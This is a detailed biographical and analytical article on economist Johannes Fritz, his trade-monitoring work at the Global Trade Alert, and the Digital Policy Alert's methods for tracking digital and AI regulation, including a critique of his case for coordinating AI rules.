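# Johannes Fritz, trade economist and head of the Digital Policy Alert

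## Who is Johannes Fritz, and what did he do before he turned to digital rules?

Johannes Fritz is an economist and the chief executive of the St.Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, a Swiss non-profit foundation that monitors how governments affect international commerce. He also leads its Digital Policy Alert, a public database of government rules for the digital economy, according to his author page at IMD, a business school in Lausanne.

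Fritz has a doctorate in economics from the University of St.Gallen and further training in computational text analysis and machine learning from the University of California at Berkeley, according to his ProMarket contributor page. Computational text analysis uses software to sort and compare more documents than anyone could read. Much of his later work involves finding the notices that matter among the thousands that governments publish in many languages.

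Until 2021, Fritz worked mainly on trade and mainly with Simon Evenett. Fritz's page on RePEc, an economics index, lists papers from 2011 to 2022, and Evenett co-authored all of them. Evenett, the senior of the two, was professor of international trade at St.Gallen until he moved to IMD in 2024. He founded the project in which Fritz made his career.

### The Global Trade Alert

That project is the Global Trade Alert, an independent monitor of government measures that affect international commerce. Evenett launched it in June 2009, during the global financial crisis. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had promised in Washington in November 2008 and again in London in April 2009 to avoid protectionism, but nobody had a good way to check whether they kept their word. Evenett (2009), in *Global Trade Alert*, observed that governments were writing nationalistic conditions into stimulus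 packages, bailouts and subsidies rather than raising tariffs across the board as they had in the early 1930s. Outsiders had more trouble seeing these conditions. He expected peer pressure to restrain governments if somebody supplied current and complete information. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, joined with research institutes around the world to supply it. The first funders included the British government and the World Bank; the organisers wanted many funders so that no single one would have, or seem to have, much influence.

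Each entry in the original design described a state measure that discriminates against foreign commercial interests. Evenett defined these broadly to include imports, exports, foreign investment, intellectual property and foreign employees, whether or not a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement covered the measure. Researchers had to document the discrimination, write a neutral explanation and use trade data to work out which partner countries the measure was likely to hurt. They did not rule on whether it was legal or "protectionist". Because the proof would ideally be a published regulation, Evenett expected to catch more discrimination written into law than discrimination in practice, such as a customs office quietly slowing down foreign goods.

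The monitor's staff now record liberalising measures as well as discriminatory ones, follow more than 60 markets and link each entry to an official source, according to Global Trade Alert's *About Us*.

The WTO has its own monitoring exercise, which also dates from early 2009 and produces reports twice a year. WTO members are supposed to notify the organisation of changes in their trade policies, but Evenett (2021), in his Vienna lecture *Transparency, Trade Policy & The Global Trade Alert*, complained of "missing, incomplete, and late notifications" on all manner of policies. Global Trade Alert staff search for the measures themselves and need no government's agreement before they publish. According to Global Trade Alert's own history, the International Monetary Fund judged in 2016 that the monitor had "the most comprehensive coverage" of measures that restrict or free trade. But a raw count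 gives a minor licensing rule the same weight as a tariff on a whole industry, so working out how much harm was done requires an estimate of how much trade each measure affects. Much of Fritz's early research produced such estimates.

### Trade research with Evenett

Evenett and Fritz were publishing together by 2010. In their first paper in the RePEc list, *Die negativen Auswirkungen des krisenbezogenen Handelsprotektionismus auf die Schweizer Aussenwirtschaft* (2011), they studied how far discriminatory measures since November 2008 had damaged Swiss trade. They found small direct effects, which they attributed to the concentration of Swiss trade in a few countries and sectors, and larger indirect ones. When a government subsidises its exporters, those firms can undercut Swiss rivals in third countries. They estimated that such subsidies could put extra pressure on prices for half of Swiss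 exports by value.

The Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, gave similar figures from a study it had commissioned from Evenett. According to its *Mit Freihandelsabkommen gegen Protektionismus*, direct barriers hurt a little over 3 per cent of exports, while foreign export support put about 52 per cent at a potential disadvantage. The federation led with the larger number, which counts the exports that compete with subsidised goods somewhere, not the sales Swiss firms lost.

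Fritz next studied China, where exporters pay value-added tax on their inputs and get part of it back as a rebate. The government changes the rebate rate often. In *Beyond dollar exchange-rate targeting*, Evenett, Fritz and Jing (2012) argued that observers had focused on China's exchange rate and overlooked these changes, which amounted to a systematic way of managing exports. They estimated that one extra per cent of rebate raised the profitability of a typical exporter who benefited by 12 per cent, and by 18 per cent in export processing zones. The effect is large because margins are thin. If an exporter makes 8 yuan of profit on every 100 yuan of sales, one more yuan of rebate raises that profit by 12.5 per cent.

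Gourdon, Monjon and Poncet (2014), in *Incomplete VAT rebates to exporters*, cited a 2010 report by Evenett and Fritz that ranked the rebate system as the most important discriminatory measure by the amount of trade covered. The three then worked with Laura Hering on *Export management and incomplete VAT rebates to exporters*, which tested how the rebates affect export volumes. They used city-level data for 2003 to 2012, with one kind of processing trade that is ineligible for the rebates as a comparison group. Eligible export quantities rose by 6.5 per cent for each percentage point of rebate. This is good evidence that the rebates mattered, but it does not test the 12 per cent figure, which concerns profits.

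A third paper, *What is Holding Back EU Exports to China?* (2013), gives less support to the idea that protectionism explains disappointing exports. In it, Evenett, Fritz and Wermelinger studied what determined the share of exports that each of the first 15 European Union members sent to China between 2000 and 2010. They found that China's growing share of world spending was the most important factor. Differences in labour costs within Europe, commercial diplomacy and "murky" Chinese protectionism during the crisis also played a part.

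From then on, Fritz published mostly in the Global Trade Alert's own reports. The EconBiz library catalogue entry *Johannes Fritz* lists 14 of them under his name. The series' 19th report, *Global Trade Plateaus* (Evenett and Fritz, 2016), covered stagnating world trade, the conflict over steel and the return of rules that require firms to use local inputs. Two reports appeared in 2019. *Jaw Jaw not War War* dealt with WTO reform and included chapters on the tariff war between the United States and China and on large but little-noticed trade distortions. *Going It Alone?* reviewed three years of populist trade policy, and one of its chapters argued that the share of world trade affected by discrimination had not grown in those years.

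The reports are somewhat at odds with one of Evenett's early promises. In 2009 he wrote that the Global Trade Alert would not name and shame, and that others could judge. The 2016 report, for example, has a chapter called "Which G20 nations distort commerce most often?"

### The COVID-19 trade dataset

The monitor's work during the pandemic best shows how it operates. Early in 2020, many governments stopped exports of masks and medicines, and many cut tariffs on imports of the same goods. The Global Trade Alert, the European University Institute and the World Bank began to track both kinds of measure weekly. *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. It first appeared as a working paper in December 2020 and later in the journal *The World Economy*. The paper lists its nine authors alphabetically, so the byline doesn't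 show how much Fritz contributed. The Global Trade Alert's team processed the data, and Fritz was at the time a project leader at the St.Gallen institute where that team worked.

Collection began with software that searched the websites of ministries, customs agencies and international organisations, along with news, social media and law firms' bulletins, for key words in major languages. Every hit became a "lead". An analyst decided whether the lead was in scope, which government had acted, what instrument it had used, which products were affected and whether the change freed or restricted trade. A second analyst confirmed, amended or rejected those choices. The team then looked for an official document. Once it had one, an analyst wrote the database entry and added the standard United Nations codes for products and sectors. Some measures in the dataset are based on press or law-firm reports,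 and a separate field records the type of evidence for each measure.

The version in the paper runs from 2 January to 9 October 2020 and holds 701 measures from 135 customs territories. After removing inconsistencies and anything announced in 2019, the authors had 645. Of these, 284 had no end date and another 52 were to end in 2021 or later. The authors set their total beside those of two international organisations on the same day:

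| Collector | Count | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Trade Alert | 645 | Food and medical goods only; no product standards |
| International Trade Centre | 338 | All goods |
| WTO, members' notifications | 245 | Three-quarters concern product standards; 58 concern other matters |
| WTO Secretariat's list | 243 | Only measures that the member concerned had verified |

The paper's criticism rests mainly on a comparison of 645 measures with 58 notifications to the WTO. The criticism is fair on the whole, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. The rule that the paper cites obliges members to report quantitative restrictions, such as bans and quotas, within six months of their entry into force. A report on a ban introduced in the summer was therefore not yet overdue in October, and the 161 tariff changes on the import side are not quantitative restrictions. The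 paper's analysis also leaves out 106 of the 645 measures. Its appendix sorts the other 539 into two main groups, 237 export controls and 302 steps to ease imports. The number of notifications can also exaggerate how open a government has been. Australia, for example, sent the WTO six notifications about a single measure. The WTO Secretariat's own list is probably a better comparison, and it still had well under half as many measures as the paper.

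Two-thirds of all the measures concerned medical goods. In mid-March 2020, restrictions on medical exports outnumbered steps to ease imports by 49 to 24. A month later, import-easing measures outnumbered export restrictions by 141 to 120, although the period is popularly remembered for export bans. To estimate the trade affected, the authors added up 2019 trade in the products named in each measure, country by country, ignoring flows below $1 million. Export curbs on medical goods covered about $135 billion of trade and import reforms about $165 billion; for food, the figures were $39 billion and $42 billion. The authors note that the medical totals may be too low because demand for medical supplies jumped in 2020.

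Many governments restricted exports and liberalised imports at the same time. Across 108 jurisdictions, 10 per cent more export restrictions on medical goods were associated with about 5 per cent more import liberalisations. The authors read this as consistent with governments using both measures to keep supplies at home.

They also estimated how much the bans raised world prices. For each product, they divided the share of world exports under a ban by the import elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, losing a tenth of supply raises the price by 5 per cent. The estimated increase averaged 3.3 per cent for medical products and 0.7 per cent for food, but was 22.2 per cent for face masks. These figures were calculated rather than observed in a market. They suggest that the estimates could be a lower bound, since the calculation leaves out restrictions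 short of a ban. But it also ignores how long each ban lasted, counting a three-week ban the same as one that lasted months, which pushes the estimates up.

The dataset was built mainly to record who did what and when, and that record is more reliable than the price estimates. Other economists have since used the dataset, including Hoekman, Santi and Shingal in a 2024 article that EUI's *COVID-19 trade policy database* lists.

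### The St.Gallen Endowment

When the working paper appeared, the Global Trade Alert was about to leave the university. On 25 November 2020, Evenett, the University of St.Gallen and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation, a Swiss foundation that promotes a liberal economic and social order, created the St.Gallen Endowment. Fritz was its chief executive from the start, according to the University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade* (2020). Thomas Schmidheiny became chairman, the university's rector became vice-chairman, and Evenett joined the board. Swiss law bars anyone from taking profits out of a foundation like the Endowment.

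The University of St.Gallen's German announcement, *Neue Stiftung gegründet, um die Forschungsarbeit des «Global Trade Alert»* (2020), gives the reasons more openly. The project had outgrown a university institute, and independence would give it a broader financial base and a board with well-known outsiders. The Endowment began hosting the monitor on 1 January 2021 and took over its staff.

Besides keeping a database, the new foundation pursues "prosperity, freedom and peace between nations" through undistorted cross-border commerce, according to the World Economic Forum's *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*. A foundation with that aim cares whether governments restrict trade, even if its analysts describe each restriction neutrally. Readers can check any single entry against the official documents it links to, but the links are less help in judging the choice of what to count.

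Fritz stayed involved in the research after he took over the management. The University of St.Gallen still listed him as the Global Trade Alert's scientific head in a June 2022 press release, *29. Global Trade Alert*. By then his work was shifting towards digital policy. In 2021, the year the Digital Policy Alert began, he and Evenett had written the book chapter *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade*. In June 2022 they defended the WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions and said that a study the WTO had used was disingenuous. Their 29th report, later that month, was the first to combine the two databases. It covered about 3,000 records of regulatory developments and more than 12,000 records of trade measures that affect digital industries. In it, they called on governments to coordinate their digital rules, through the WTO or among like-minded countries.

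## What is the Digital Policy Alert, and how does it turn laws into data?

The St.Gallen Endowment launched the Digital Policy Alert in April 2021 to record changes in government rules on subjects such as data protection, online content, competition, taxation and AI. The month before, Evenett and Fritz had set out what they thought was wrong with existing lists of digital rules and what a better one should contain.

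They compared three lists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had an index of restrictions on digital services based on 143 measures from 2010 to 2020, none of them for Canada. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, had collected more than 1,700 measures from 64 jurisdictions by December 2017 but seemed to have stopped. The US government's yearly reports on foreign trade barriers contained 116 digital measures by 40 governments. Those reports rely heavily on complaints from American companies and leave out barriers in the United States. Rules on data were the largest category in all three lists, which otherwise had little in common. Evenett and Fritz blamed incentives: academics gain little from years of data collection, officials at international organisations prefer quick results, and many governments do not cooperate.

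They also explained why the Global Trade Alert's test, whether a measure discriminates against foreign firms, would have to change for digital policy. The answer is usually clear for a tariff, but a privacy law may raise costs for everybody. And while nobody records a tariff that a government did not impose, a lack of data protection or copyright rules affects how firms behave. Evenett and Fritz therefore proposed collecting over 30 facts about each measure, including whether it treated foreign and local firms alike, whether it was transparent, whether it followed international standards and whether foreigners could comment on the draft.

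### Who founded it

Sources differ on who gets credit for the Digital Policy Alert. According to the World Economic Forum's *Simon Evenett*, Evenett founded both the Global Trade Alert and the Digital Policy Alert. The Digital Policy Alert's website lists Fritz as managing director and Tommaso Giardini as associate director but names no founder. The Hinrich Foundation's *Why digital fragmentation is on the rise* calls Evenett and Fritz "pioneers" of the two databases.

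Evenett wrote in the acknowledgements of *Emergent Digital Fragmentation* (2022), which he co-wrote with Fritz, that Fritz and Giardini were responsible for the Digital Policy Alert team, which then had nine other members. He also thanked Fritz for "taking forward" the project. Evenett thus has the clearest claim to be its founder, while Fritz and Giardini have run the database since at least 2022.

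The team calls its work the world's first public and independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy. That is an exaggeration, since ECIPE's list was also public and came from outside government. But ECIPE stopped updating its list, and the Digital Policy Alert team has kept going for more than five years.

### From a government notice to an entry

*The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes a workflow that combines technology with human judgement. Analysts first decide whether a change is in scope. It must affect the digital economy and date from 1 January 2020 or later, but it can come from any branch of government. Bills, executive orders and regulators' investigations all qualify, as do court decisions with general implications.

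The next steps resemble those at the Global Trade Alert. Each entry gets a link to the official text and goes through a two-step review before publication. In their 2021 paper, Evenett and Fritz expected software to do much of the searching, because governments now publish so much on websites and in official journals. They wanted trained people to add the details that make different countries' measures comparable.

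Analysts classify the authority responsible for each rule by country, branch of government, type of body and whether it acts at national or another level. They classify the rule's substance by broad policy area (such as data governance), policy instrument within that area (such as data protection regulation) and the economic activity the rule targets. Many entries also have a tag for the concern behind the rule, such as accountability. Users can use these tags to find every data protection rule for AI developers that a national executive has issued.

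Fritz and Giardini count interventions and events. An intervention is a government measure, and an event is a dated step in its development. A law may begin with a proposal or a consultation, go through deliberation, and then be adopted and enter into force. If a government later revokes it, the revocation is also an event. Analysts attach each new event to the existing intervention, so a reader can see the measure's current status and how it got there.

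At first the team covered the G20 countries, the European Union and its member states, and Switzerland. In February 2025 Fritz and Giardini updated the handbook to include a policy instrument for government access to data and eight African countries: Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Morocco and Algeria. By July 2025 the team was also following six South-East Asian countries (Giardini 2025, *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*).

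The database grew from about 1,700 changes in June 2022 to more than 3,800 in 2023, according to the University of Zurich's *Digital Policy Alert*. By July 2025 Giardini put the number of interventions at over 10,000. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* later listed 12,806 interventions and 23,243 events. Anyone may download and reuse the data.

### One Chinese law in the database

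China's rules for AI companions illustrate how the scheme works. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, traced the draft to worries that users become addicted to or dependent on human-like chatbots. A Chinese standards body had named those risks in a safety framework in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, consulted on the draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. It adopted the final version on 10 April with four other bodies. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, lists these as the state planning commission, the ministries of industry and public security, and the market regulator.

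According to Buza and Giardini (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, the final measures forbid providers from manipulating users through emotional dependence or offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Providers must identify under-age users, switch them to a "minor mode" and obtain parental consent for those under 14.

Digital Policy Alert analysts did not enter all this as one measure. They split the law by subject and opened a separate intervention for each. There are at least six:

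| Policy instrument | Policy area | Concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI authority governance | Design and testing standards | Accountability |
| Organisational requirement | Other operating conditions | Human oversight |
| Cybersecurity regulation | Data governance | Data governance |
| Data protection regulation | Data governance | None listed |
| User right | Consumer protection | Consumer protection |
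| Content moderation regulation | Content moderation | None listed |

The authority tags are the same throughout (executive branch, "other regulatory body" and national level), as is the economic activity (machine learning and AI development).

The Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures* covers who supervises the services. Its timeline has four events: the opening of the consultation, its close, the adoption in April and the entry into force on 15 July. Each event has a short description and a link to the regulator's text. *Organisational requirement in Interim Measures* has the same four dates but covers Article 9, and *Cybersecurity regulation in Interim Measures* covers Article 16. The analysts labelled users' rights as consumer protection, as *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures* shows.

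Descriptions can be detailed. The Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on data protection covers the draft's Article 10, which would require providers to use training data that conform to "core socialist values". Providers would also have to clean and label the data, check the security of synthetic data and ensure that all the data were legal and traceable. Other provisions would stop providers from passing records of users' interactions to third parties and would let users delete those records.

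The dates match outside reports. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (*China Daily*, 2026) reported the April release and the July start, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* confirmed that the rules took effect on 15 July.

The entries are less consistent than the scheme suggests. The Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on content moderation begins with the adoption in April, although the supervision, organisation and cybersecurity entries go back to the December draft. The services in the law's English title are "anthropomorphic" in some entries and "humanised" in others, so a user who searches for only one of these words may miss some of the entries on the law.

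### Clairk

For people who need a law's full wording rather than a summary, the Digital Policy Alert team offers Clairk, a free set of tools for legal texts. One tool uses colours to mark the passages a reader wants to compare across laws, guidance and enforcement rulings from different countries. Another is a chatbot that answers questions about official texts in the user's own language. Organisations with confidential questions can keep the documents and run the language model on their own computers.

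The team calls the chatbot highly accurate but gives no error rate alongside the claim. A lawyer would still have to check its answers against the relevant article, which the comparison tool makes easier.

### What a count cannot show

The Chinese example also shows why the totals are a poor measure of how strictly a country regulates. One law produced at least six interventions, four of which contain 14 events in total. A law of the same length on a single subject might produce one intervention. Splitting laws by subject does help users compare, say, cybersecurity duties across countries.

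The totals also mix very different kinds of acts. Users of the Digital Policy Alert website can separate binding from non-binding policies and implemented from unimplemented ones. Anyone who compares countries should do so, because otherwise a draft counts as much as a statute. The Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* includes a progress report on crypto-asset standards by the Financial Action Task Force, an international body. Analysts tagged its implementers as "Developing Countries" and "Developed Countries". Another entry records that Poland signed a letter of intent to join an international organisation for digital cooperation.

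A rule labelled "in force" is not necessarily enforced. The label for the Chinese measures changed on 15 July 2026, but that doesn't show whether chatbots in China behaved differently afterwards. The team also records investigations and court decisions, so readers can look for cases against particular companies. But readers can learn little from the number of cases about how many violations went unpunished or whether most firms complied.

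The totals also depend on what the database covers. Some of the growth since 2022 comes from adding countries and instruments rather than from more regulation. Because coverage starts in 2020, a country that passed a thorough privacy law in 2018 and has not changed it since can look less active than one that keeps amending a weak law. Governments that consult the public generate more recorded events than governments that issue decrees without warning. The database covers just over 50 jurisdictions, which leaves out most of the world's countries. *Global trends in digital trade policies and practices* introduces a rival database that covers 146.

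The Chinese entries also lack some of what the 2021 plan proposed. They have no tag for whether foreign firms gain or lose, which fits Evenett and Fritz's doubts about judging that for digital rules. And because the team tracks changes, it doesn't record where a government has never written a law, although Evenett and Fritz had wanted to map such gaps.

### "Flying blind": the June 2022 report

Evenett and Fritz first used the new database on a large scale in *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, the 29th Global Trade Alert report. They warned that policymakers were "flying blind". The last broad inventory, ECIPE's, was four years old, and no international organisation had a mandate to keep one. Officials therefore learned too little from each other's choices and wrote rules with little thought for their effects abroad.

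They saw a danger in regulatory fragmentation, meaning differences between national rules that make it costly or impossible to offer the same service in several countries. They treated it as one cause of a wider digital fragmentation, which can also arise from technical incompatibilities or from companies closing off their platforms. In *The perils of unilateralism*, a short version of the report, Evenett and Fritz named two ways rules can diverge. Some countries may lack a law that is widely regarded as necessary, or the same kind of law may have materially different provisions between countries.

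Matching laws do not guarantee an open market. If ten countries all ban the transfer of data abroad, a company cannot move data between them. Rules can also hamper foreign firms without singling them out. *Deterring digital trade without discrimination* (2023), which draws on the same database, makes this point in its title.

The economic argument is that many digital firms become more efficient as they grow, so a firm that must adapt its service to each country loses part of that advantage. Small firms are the most vulnerable because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of adapting. If unusual rules make a small country expensive to serve, foreign suppliers may leave it. Smaller markets also weaken the incentive to invest in new products.

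Evenett and Fritz accepted that governments may regulate, and they saw a strong case for rules on hacking, the misuse of personal data and the improper use of AI. They wanted officials to check whether a rule treated foreign and local firms equally, was transparent and predictable, and gave all firms the same rights of due process. They thought the defenders of a discriminatory rule should show that nothing less harmful would achieve the same aim.

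European and G20 governments had taken 1,731 legal and regulatory steps since the start of 2020. Of these, 55 per cent had led to state action and 41 per cent were still in progress. Governments were most active in data governance, content moderation and competition enforcement. Regulatory developments rose from 71 in the first quarter of 2020 to 217 in the first quarter of 2022. A third of world trade in digital goods faced barriers to market access.

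Part of the threefold rise could come from how the team collected the data. It launched the database in April 2021 and must have filled in much of 2020 afterwards, when short consultations and withdrawn drafts are harder to find. A rise in the number of rules also doesn't show that the rules diverge. For evidence of divergence, the authors relied on closer comparisons of data and content rules, and they found China, the European Union, India, Russia and the United States heading in different directions on data.

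Their evidence of harm to companies was weaker. They quoted several executives who disliked fragmentation, but Zoom's head of public policy said that losing access to some markets would be "an incremental pain in the neck, not a catastrophic one". They also cited a Japanese government survey on which digital policies interested firms with operations abroad. Of 780 respondents in Europe, 20 per cent picked rules on sending sensitive information across borders, and about 46 per cent picked nothing in particular. Firms that had already stayed away from Europe because of its rules would not appear in that survey.

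## What did his comparison of AI laws find, and does his case for coordination hold?

Between April and July 2024, Fritz, Giardini and the Digital Policy Alert team published a comparison of AI rules in seven jurisdictions. Dozens of governments had endorsed the same international principles for AI, and the team wanted to know whether their national rules also matched. It found that they mostly did not. Giardini and Fritz (2024) brought the findings together in June in *The Anatomy of AI Rules*. At least two of the texts compared are now defunct and others have changed, so the study records the rules as they stood in mid-2024.

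### Eleven rulebooks and five principles

The team compared eleven AI rulebooks, meaning laws, bills or guidelines that set requirements for AI providers. *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) gave the legal status of each. Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea had only proposed legislation. China had three regulations in force, covering recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and similar content. The European Union's AI Act was published in the EU's official journal in July 2024, with its duties due to start over the following years. The three American texts were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's executive order on AI and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three were final, but according to the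 paper none directly bound companies, which left China's three regulations as the only rulebooks that companies already had to obey.

Analysts read each rulebook paragraph by paragraph and tagged its provisions using a list of 74 requirements, such as watermarking or incident notification. Countries often use different names for the same duty, so the list gave each duty a single name. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, defended this with the duck test, which identifies a thing by its observable traits.

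They then matched every requirement to one of the five OECD AI Principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They counted a duty to report incidents towards safety and a duty to assess risks towards accountability. Ministers adopted the principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles are not binding, and 47 governments had endorsed them by mid-2024.

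### What the comparison found

Governments gave the five principles different weight. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (2024), Fritz and Giardini reported that accountability made up over 40 per cent of the requirements in the EU AI Act and over 30 per cent in the American texts. China devoted over 30 per cent to fairness, the largest share of any jurisdiction and about twice the EU's. Safety made up about 20 per cent across jurisdictions. Transparency made up about a quarter of the requirements in the four countries with draft laws, 15 per cent in China and the EU, and under 10 per cent in the United States. Inclusive growth had its largest share in the United States, at slightly over 10 per cent.

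These percentages depend heavily on how the OECD defines its principles. In May 2024 the OECD moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and the team moved its risk-related requirements to match. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, reported that accountability's overall share rose by 8 points to 32 per cent, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, while Canada's safety share fell by 19 points, although no government had changed its rules. Canada's low safety share therefore mainly reflects the OECD's categories rather than a lack of concern for safety.

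The comparison may also depend on how often each text repeats a duty. In *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (2024), Fritz and Giardini reported 744 uses of the 74 requirements. Only three requirements appeared in all seven jurisdictions, and over a third appeared in just one or two. Given that spread, counting each requirement once per rulebook would give at most about 640 uses, so the team must have counted some requirements several times within the same text. If the percentages rest on the same count, a long statute that mentions risk assessment in six articles scores higher on accountability than a short one that imposes the same duty in a sentence. Neither the counts nor the percentages measure how strict a duty is.

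The finding about overlap is more reliable because it doesn't depend on weights. The three requirements common to all seven jurisdictions concern data protection, non-discrimination and disclosing technical documentation. The result still depends partly on how finely the team divided its categories. The rulebooks would have looked more alike if the team had used 20 broad requirements instead of 74 narrow ones.

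Fritz and Giardini also found that AI rules draw on ten policy areas. Over half of the 744 uses fell under two of them: regulatory compliance and transparency, and design and testing standards. The rest came from areas such as consumer protection, data governance, content moderation, competition, intellectual property and labour law. Governments used six areas to implement fairness and six to implement safety. This makes coordination harder than it is for data transfers, where governments already struggle with one set of differences. Two governments that agree on fairness in AI can still disagree about whether to pursue it through privacy or consumer law, and about what that law should require.

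### One principle, three sets of duties

Transparency shows how this happens. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz started from two worries that governments share: people may not realise that they are dealing with AI, and they may not know how it reached a result. China, the EU and Brazil's draft turned those worries into different duties:

| Duty | China | European Union | Brazil (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
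| Mark AI-generated content | A label that does not obstruct the content, with stricter rules on placement where the public might be confused | A machine-readable mark, plus disclosure of deepfakes and of some texts on matters of public interest | No such duty listed |
| Tell people that AI is in use | A basic notice for recommendation algorithms | Notice for high-risk systems and any system that interacts with people, in various formats | Notice for systems that interact with people, with rules on the design of the interface |
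| Explain on request how the system works | No such right listed | Only for people affected by high-risk systems | For all AI systems, with a precise list of what to explain |

South Korea's draft gave a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems, as the EU does, but had the most detailed procedure for requesting one. Only the EU made exceptions to the right to know that AI is in use, for instance in criminal investigations or where its use is obvious.

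These differences all create work for companies, but few conflict. A company can satisfy both China and the EU by putting a visible label and a machine-readable mark on the same picture, and it can give Brazil's fuller explanation to everyone. Differences in scope are more troublesome because the company has to work out which of its products each country's rules cover. The comparison shows where rules differ, but judging whether a difference hurts anyone would require knowing the cost of complying with both versions.

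### The argument for coordination

Fritz and Giardini made their case for a wider audience in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want much the same things from AI regulation, as their support for the OECD AI Principles shows.
2. Because they do not coordinate, they write different rules even when they share an aim.
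3. Complying with many different rules is expensive, especially for small firms, so some firms will leave markets or stay out of them.
4. Countries that lose AI services lose innovation, and if only large firms can afford to operate everywhere, competition suffers too.
5. Governments should therefore coordinate their rules.

They use "coordination" to mean interoperability, or making different systems work together, and consider a single law for the world neither realistic nor desirable. Their example is a "crosswalk" in which Singapore's digital regulator and NIST matched the parts of their AI frameworks. The example is encouraging but easy, since NIST's framework does not bind companies. If two governments had conflicting statutes, one of the governments would have to change its law.

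Fritz and Giardini add that uncoordinated rules can defeat their own purpose. When an AI system causes harm, several authorities may demand a report, each with its own deadline and form, which takes time the firm could have spent fixing the problem. People who get used to labels on some kinds of AI content may also assume that anything unlabelled was made by a human. Both concerns are sensible, but international coordination would solve only part of either. Fritz and Giardini point out that Brazil and the EU were adding AI incident reports to those their own cybersecurity and privacy laws already required, an overlap that each could fix alone. And if every country labelled only deepfakes, people could still wrongly assume that unlabelled text was written by a human.

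They stress how quickly governments are acting, but their totals are hard to compare. In ProMarket they counted over 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers "in the past year alone". In April 2024 they had counted over 600 AI-related developments since 2021, and in June they counted over 600 aimed at AI providers since January 2023. The two totals of 600 must differ in scope, unless governments did almost nothing about AI in 2021 and 2022, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. In *AI compliance is a strategy problem*, Giardini (2024) reported over 440 developments in the year to August 2024, including 171 in the United States, 99 in the EU and its member states, and 56 in the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom came third despite having no AI statute or government AI bill. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described legislative activity as still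 growing at every level. American state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation.

### Do firms really leave?

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Fritz and Giardini support with four examples from three companies. Meta had delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns. OpenAI had left China in 2024. Apple had removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store because of new rules, and it was not going to bring its own AI to Europe because of antitrust regulation.

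These cases show that regulation can keep AI products out of a market, but not that differences between countries' AI rules did so. Antitrust law is not an AI rule, and the authors give no reason for OpenAI's exit. Apple removed the Chinese apps because of what China's rules required, and it might have done the same if no other country had regulated AI. A company can find one country's law too strict or too unclear without objecting to differences between countries' laws. To show that the differences matter, one would need to find firms that could accept each country's rules on their own but gave up because there were so many sets of rules.

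All three companies are also among those best able to pay for lawyers, but the argument is mainly about small firms. A start-up that never opens in a second country doesn't announce it, so such cases are hard to observe. Evenett and Fritz's 2022 report on digital fragmentation had the same gap. The premise is plausible, but in 2024 it was still a prediction illustrated by some examples.

Some evidence suggests that complying with several laws at once may take less work than a count of their differences implies. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2025) examined over 40 regulatory documents from the perspective of organisations that have to comply. They too found the regulations complex, but they also found controls that overlap between frameworks. Where one control satisfies several laws, complying with the second law takes less work than complying with the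 first.

### Is diversity a problem or an experiment?

Fritz and Giardini also see an advantage in rules that differ between jurisdictions, because governments are still learning how to regulate AI and can copy what works elsewhere. A country drafting a right to information could take the list of contents from Brazil, the procedure from South Korea and the exceptions from the EU.

This conflicts with their call for urgency, because if nobody knows which rules work, governments that align early may align on bad ones. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz answer that the period of experiment will end anyway. Firms will build their compliance around the rules of China, the EU and the United States, leaving other governments less room to propose anything new. That is a fair reason to compare rules early. But in mid-2024 most of the eleven rulebooks were drafts, voluntary or not yet applied, so governments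 could compare little except wording, and nobody could say, for example, whether Brazil's explanations helped anyone.

The case for a shared vocabulary and for public comparisons of legal texts holds up, since both help governments whether they want to align their laws or just borrow from each other's. The case for aligning the duties themselves is weaker until there are results. Fritz and Giardini have a stake in this, because they recommend their own database and Clairk for the work, though both are free.

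### What if governments want different things?

A more serious challenge concerns the first two premises. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government then tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, and companies may finally leave. Governments also compete with one another for investment and strategic advantage. The three expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules for things like training data and computing infrastructure and cooperate only where it benefits them. They consider global harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term. In the abstract, they predict "headwinds" for it and suggest that countries with similar interests may form clubs instead.

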